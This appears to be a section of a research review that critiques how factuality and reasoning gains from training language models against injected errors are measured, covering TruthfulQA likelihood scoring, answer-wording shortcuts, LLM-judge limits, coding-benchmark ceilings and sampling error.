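Even a test large enough to show that a gain is real may not measure what its name suggests. This problem is most serious for truthfulness. TruthfulQA accounts for about 72% of SeaPO's average improvement on Qwen2.5-7B, and the model doesn't write any answers in the version that Rao and colleagues used.

### How TruthfulQA turns likelihoods into scores

Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA mainly for written answers and added a multiple-choice task that is quicker to score. They wrote several true and false answers to each question. A program calculates how likely the model is to write each answer separately, so the options never appear together in the model's input.

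Let $p(a)$ be the probability of answer $a$, $T$ the set of true answers, $F$ the set of false ones and $a^*$ the best true answer. With the definitions that Guo and colleagues give, the scores for one question are

$$\text{MC1}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p(a^*)>\max_{a\in F}p(a)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \text{MC2}=\frac{\sum_{a\in T}p(a)}{\sum_{a\in T}p(a)+\sum_{a\in F}p(a)}$$

The published scores are averages over all the questions.

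One question asks whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. With made-up answers and probabilities, training might have this effect:

| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No, coughing cannot stop a heart attack (best true answer) | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Coughing has no effect on a heart attack (true) | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| Coughing can help stop a heart attack (false) | 0.40% | 0.04% |
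| Yes, if you cough hard enough (false) | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| MC1 | 0 | 1 |
| MC2 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

Both scores rise sharply even though the true answers become half as likely, because the false answers fell even more in probability. Together, the four answers made up 0.8% of what the model might write before training and 0.2% afterward. Neither score depends on the model's other possible responses, which could include other false answers.

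Training against invented text directly affects MC1 and MC2 scores because these metrics compare the likelihoods of fixed responses, and DPO and KTO change such likelihoods. On GSM8K, by contrast, the model has to write a solution that ends in the right number.

### Picking the right answer without the question

Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that simple rules could in theory reach 79.6% on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions without using the text of the question. MC1 questions have four or five options, according to *No One Size Fits All* (2026), so guessing would score 20% to 25%. One rule discards any option that implies another, because if it were correct, both would be, and only one can be. For example, it discards "Jesus turned water into wine", which implies "water can be turned into wine". The other rule picks the odd one out, because the false options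 often paraphrase one another.

These rules help only a model that sees all the options at once. SeaPO and ICD score each answer separately, so the rules can't explain their gains.

In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that has one true and one false answer per question. They found that nearly all models scored higher on it than on the original, and concluded that the original's extra options hadn't helped models much. The higher scores are weak evidence for this, because guessing scores 50% when there are only two options.

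The new version also has shortcuts. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on half of the answer pairs, without the questions. The model picked the true answer in 83% of the remaining pairs.

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, reached 68.9% accuracy with a much simpler classifier. It uses six features of an answer's wording, such as its length and the number of negations and hedges. The negation count matters most, and without it accuracy falls to 62.5%. The project page reports that 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. This difference is partly to be expected, since the questions are about misconceptions and the truthful reply is often "no".

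Unlike Turner's rules, these cues can affect likelihood scores, because they are present in each answer when it is scored on its own. Training that makes a model more likely to start with "No" should raise its scores whether or not it has learned any facts. Length could have a similar effect, because the true answers are slightly longer than the false ones and SeaPO may have taught models to avoid short answers.

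ICD's training data comes from HaluEval and has an even stronger cue, the length of the answers. Namjoo and colleagues found that HaluEval's false answers average 11.2 words, while its true ones average 2.3. ICD's weak model may therefore have learned the style of the false answers as well as their content.

New evidence also supports the suspicion that Likra's negative head learned the style of wrong options. Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the options alone, and it reached 87% on HellaSwag, one of Likra's two tests.

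Namjoo and colleagues made a cleaned set of 476 TruthfulQA pairs that researchers can use to check for such effects. They repeatedly removed the pair that most strengthened the difference in wording between true and false answers, then restored any pairs they could without bringing the difference back. Their six features barely distinguish true answers from false ones in the cleaned set. If SeaPO's gain remained about as large on this set, these cues would be unlikely to explain it.

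### What happens when the model writes the answer

In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) trained models against injected errors and measured both likelihoods and written answers. GPT-4o-mini labeled each response in a public preference dataset as factual or not. A language model then rewrote some of the factual responses to include two or three subtle errors. If a preferred response was false and the rejected one true, the researchers swapped them.

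Their method, F-DPO, changes the DPO loss for each pair to

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

where $m$ is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. $\Delta h$ is 1 if the preferred response is true and the rejected one false, and 0 if both are true or both are false. In ordinary DPO, a pair's weight falls below 0.5 as soon as $m$ is positive. With the recommended $\lambda$ of 100, the weight for a true and false pair stays above 0.5 until $m$ reaches 100. F-DPO therefore keeps pushing the two likelihoods apart long after DPO would have eased off.

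The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B. The hallucination rate is the share of written answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Measure | Before | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA MC1 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 58.5 |
| TruthfulQA MC2 | 35.7 | 36.2 | 53.1 |
| Word overlap between written TruthfulQA answers and true ones | 31.5 | 31.8 | 30.6 |
| Hallucination rate, held-out questions from the same dataset | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
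| Hallucination rate, AlpacaEval | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Average factuality out of 10, AlpacaEval | 8.88 | 8.85 | 8.83 |

F-DPO clearly improved the likelihood scores and the answers to questions like those in training, but it barely changed results on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests from outside the training data. Across the seven models that Chaduvula and colleagues tested, the average factuality score rose by 0.83 on the held-out questions and by 0.01 on AlpacaEval. One reason is that six of the seven models already had hallucination rates below 5% on AlpacaEval, which left little room for improvement.

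Word overlap is a crude measure, because a false answer can share most of its words with a true one, but overlap moved in the opposite direction from MC1. When Chaduvula and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on factual answers, overlap rose to 38.3 and MC1 fell to 39.3.

The MC2 scores that Chaduvula and colleagues report are also not comparable with SeaPO's. They list 35.7 for Qwen2.5-14B before training, while Rao and colleagues list 69.2 for the same model. Chaduvula and colleagues used 500 of the 817 questions, but that can't explain a gap of 33 points, so the two groups must have calculated the score differently.

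A model could also have improved on the held-out questions by learning to satisfy one particular judge, because GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and judged the results. Its factuality scores also partly measure something other than factuality. For example, it gave a 1 to an answer that went along with a request to break an agency's encryption and a 9 to one that declined. Still, its scores agreed fairly well with human ratings on a sample of answers, with a correlation of 0.8.

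ICD's gain was also much smaller in written biographies (2.5 points) than on MC1 (8.7 points).

### Why written answers are hard to score

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues tried to reproduce the published results of five methods that train models to be more factual, and could not fully reproduce any of them. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method, and none of the five resulting models was substantially more factual in its written answers than the original model.

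These methods train on the model's own responses rather than on injected errors, so the result isn't direct evidence against SeaPO or F-DPO. But one of them uses DPO and another uses KTO, and neither loss produced a clear gain. Amatya and colleagues ran each method only once, with shorter training than in the original runs.

Some trained models scored well without being more useful. One had the highest share of supported claims in biographies, 37.4% against 35.1% before training, because it answered in a single short sentence. It averaged only 0.6 claims per biography, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model. Models that wrote longer answers often included true statements that were irrelevant to the request. When Amatya and colleagues excluded these, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 15 percentage points.

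The choice of judge also matters. Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to grade written TruthfulQA answers, but *HalluLens* (2025) reports that this judge has since been deprecated. Amatya and colleagues used GPT-4o instead. When they graded the same answers with another model, up to a third of the labels changed.

Even a correct grade can give the wrong impression if it ignores admissions of uncertainty. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a model can then only gain by guessing. Amatya and colleagues' results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, include a clear example:

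| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% |
| Trained with FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% |

The trained model has higher accuracy, but it also gives more than three times as many wrong answers. Accuracy alone does not show this increase, and MC1 would not show it either.

Better reasoning doesn't guarantee more truthful answers either. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared six pairs of models, each with one ordinary model and one trained for long reasoning. The reasoning models gave many more false answers to TruthfulQA questions. A method that raises mathematics scores therefore needs a separate test of factuality.

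### Coding scores with little room to rise

HumanEval has 164 problems, so each is worth about 0.6 points. Qwen2.5-7B scored 88.7 before SeaPO training, which left about 18 problems unsolved. A method would therefore have to improve coding a lot to produce a convincing gain.

Rao and colleagues also use pass@10, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem half the time has a $1-0.5^{10}$, or 99.9%, chance of passing. Training that raised its success rate on that problem from 50% to 90% would hardly affect the score, although someone who asked only once would be much more likely to get a correct answer.

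Only one of SeaPO's four models, Llama3-8B, gained on HumanEval, improving by 4.0 points. The other three lost between 0.1 and 1.3 points. These results provide no good evidence that training against injected errors improves coding.

Some of the other studies use harder tests. Yu and colleagues found large gains on LiveCodeBench, but they trained the model to imitate its own errors rather than injected ones.

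The best evidence for injected errors in coding is Meta's self-play experiment. It gained 52 problems out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified, too many to attribute to chance. But the model was learning to repair errors rather than avoid them, so the result doesn't show that SeaPO's approach would work on harder problems.

### Sampling error in the reasoning results

A model's score depends partly on which problems happen to be in the test. If it solves a share $p$ of $n$ problems, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this chance variation, is

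$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

Amjith and colleagues use this formula for their error bars. They report scores of 24% with training on flawed first steps and 19% without, on 100 problems each, so the standard errors are 4.3 and 3.9 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 5.8 points, which is larger than the 5-point gain. If the two kinds of training were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 39% of the time.

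This calculation treats the two scores as independent, but both models worked on the same problems. A fairer test uses only the problems that exactly one model solved. In the best case for flawed first steps, the model trained on them solved every problem the other did, plus five more. If each model were equally likely to be the one that solved each of those five, the same model would solve all five 6.25% of the time, which is still above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

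The same formula applies to other gains. The table assumes independent scores and full test sets. A ratio of about 2 or more would be unusual if the training made no difference.

| Comparison | Problems | Gain | Standard error of the gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed first steps against none, Qwen3-4B | 100 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 0.9 |
| SeaPO on HumanEval, Llama3-8B | 164 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| SeaPO on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 1,319 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
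| RISE against sampled pairs alone on MATH, Qwen2-7B | 5,000 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| SeaPO on TruthfulQA MC1, Qwen2.5-7B | 817 | 17.8 | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| SeaPO on MATH, Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 9.3 |

These figures leave out the variation between training runs, which can only be measured by repeating the training. Chaduvula and colleagues ran F-DPO three times on their smallest model, and the factuality scores varied little.

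SeaPO's gain on MATH is far too large to be sampling error, but it may not be a gain in reasoning. SeaPO reports a score of 47.2 for Qwen2.5-7B before training, while RISE reports 74.4 and a gain of only 0.7 points after training. The 27-point difference in starting scores suggests that SeaPO's test setup missed many correct answers or kept the model from reasoning well. SeaPO's scoring program counts only exact matches, so training could have raised the score just by making the answers easier for the program to read. Counting the answers it failed to read before and after training would help show whether this happened.

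### The gap in scale

Most of these experiments use models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and even within that range the gains don't change steadily with model size. SeaPO raised MC1 by 8.8 points on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 17.8 on the 7-billion one, and only 1.0 on the 14-billion one. F-DPO, however, raised MC1 by 8.5 points at 14 billion parameters.

Results from larger models are also mixed. RISE barely helped Qwen2-72B on MATH, while ICD raised Llama2-70B-Chat's MC1 score considerably. MC1 is a likelihood score and Llama2-70B-Chat is an old model, so that gain is weak evidence of how truthfully a current model would write.

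In 2021, Lin and colleagues found that the largest models were generally the least truthful on TruthfulQA, because they were better at reproducing popular misconceptions. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on the two-option version. Frontier models therefore have little room to improve on TruthfulQA, which makes it hard to use the benchmark to test whether injected errors would help them.

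OpenAI and Meta have both experimented with planted errors, OpenAI in CriticGPT and Meta in its self-play model. These research projects don't show whether any laboratory trains its released frontier models on planted errors, or whether doing so would make those models more truthful.
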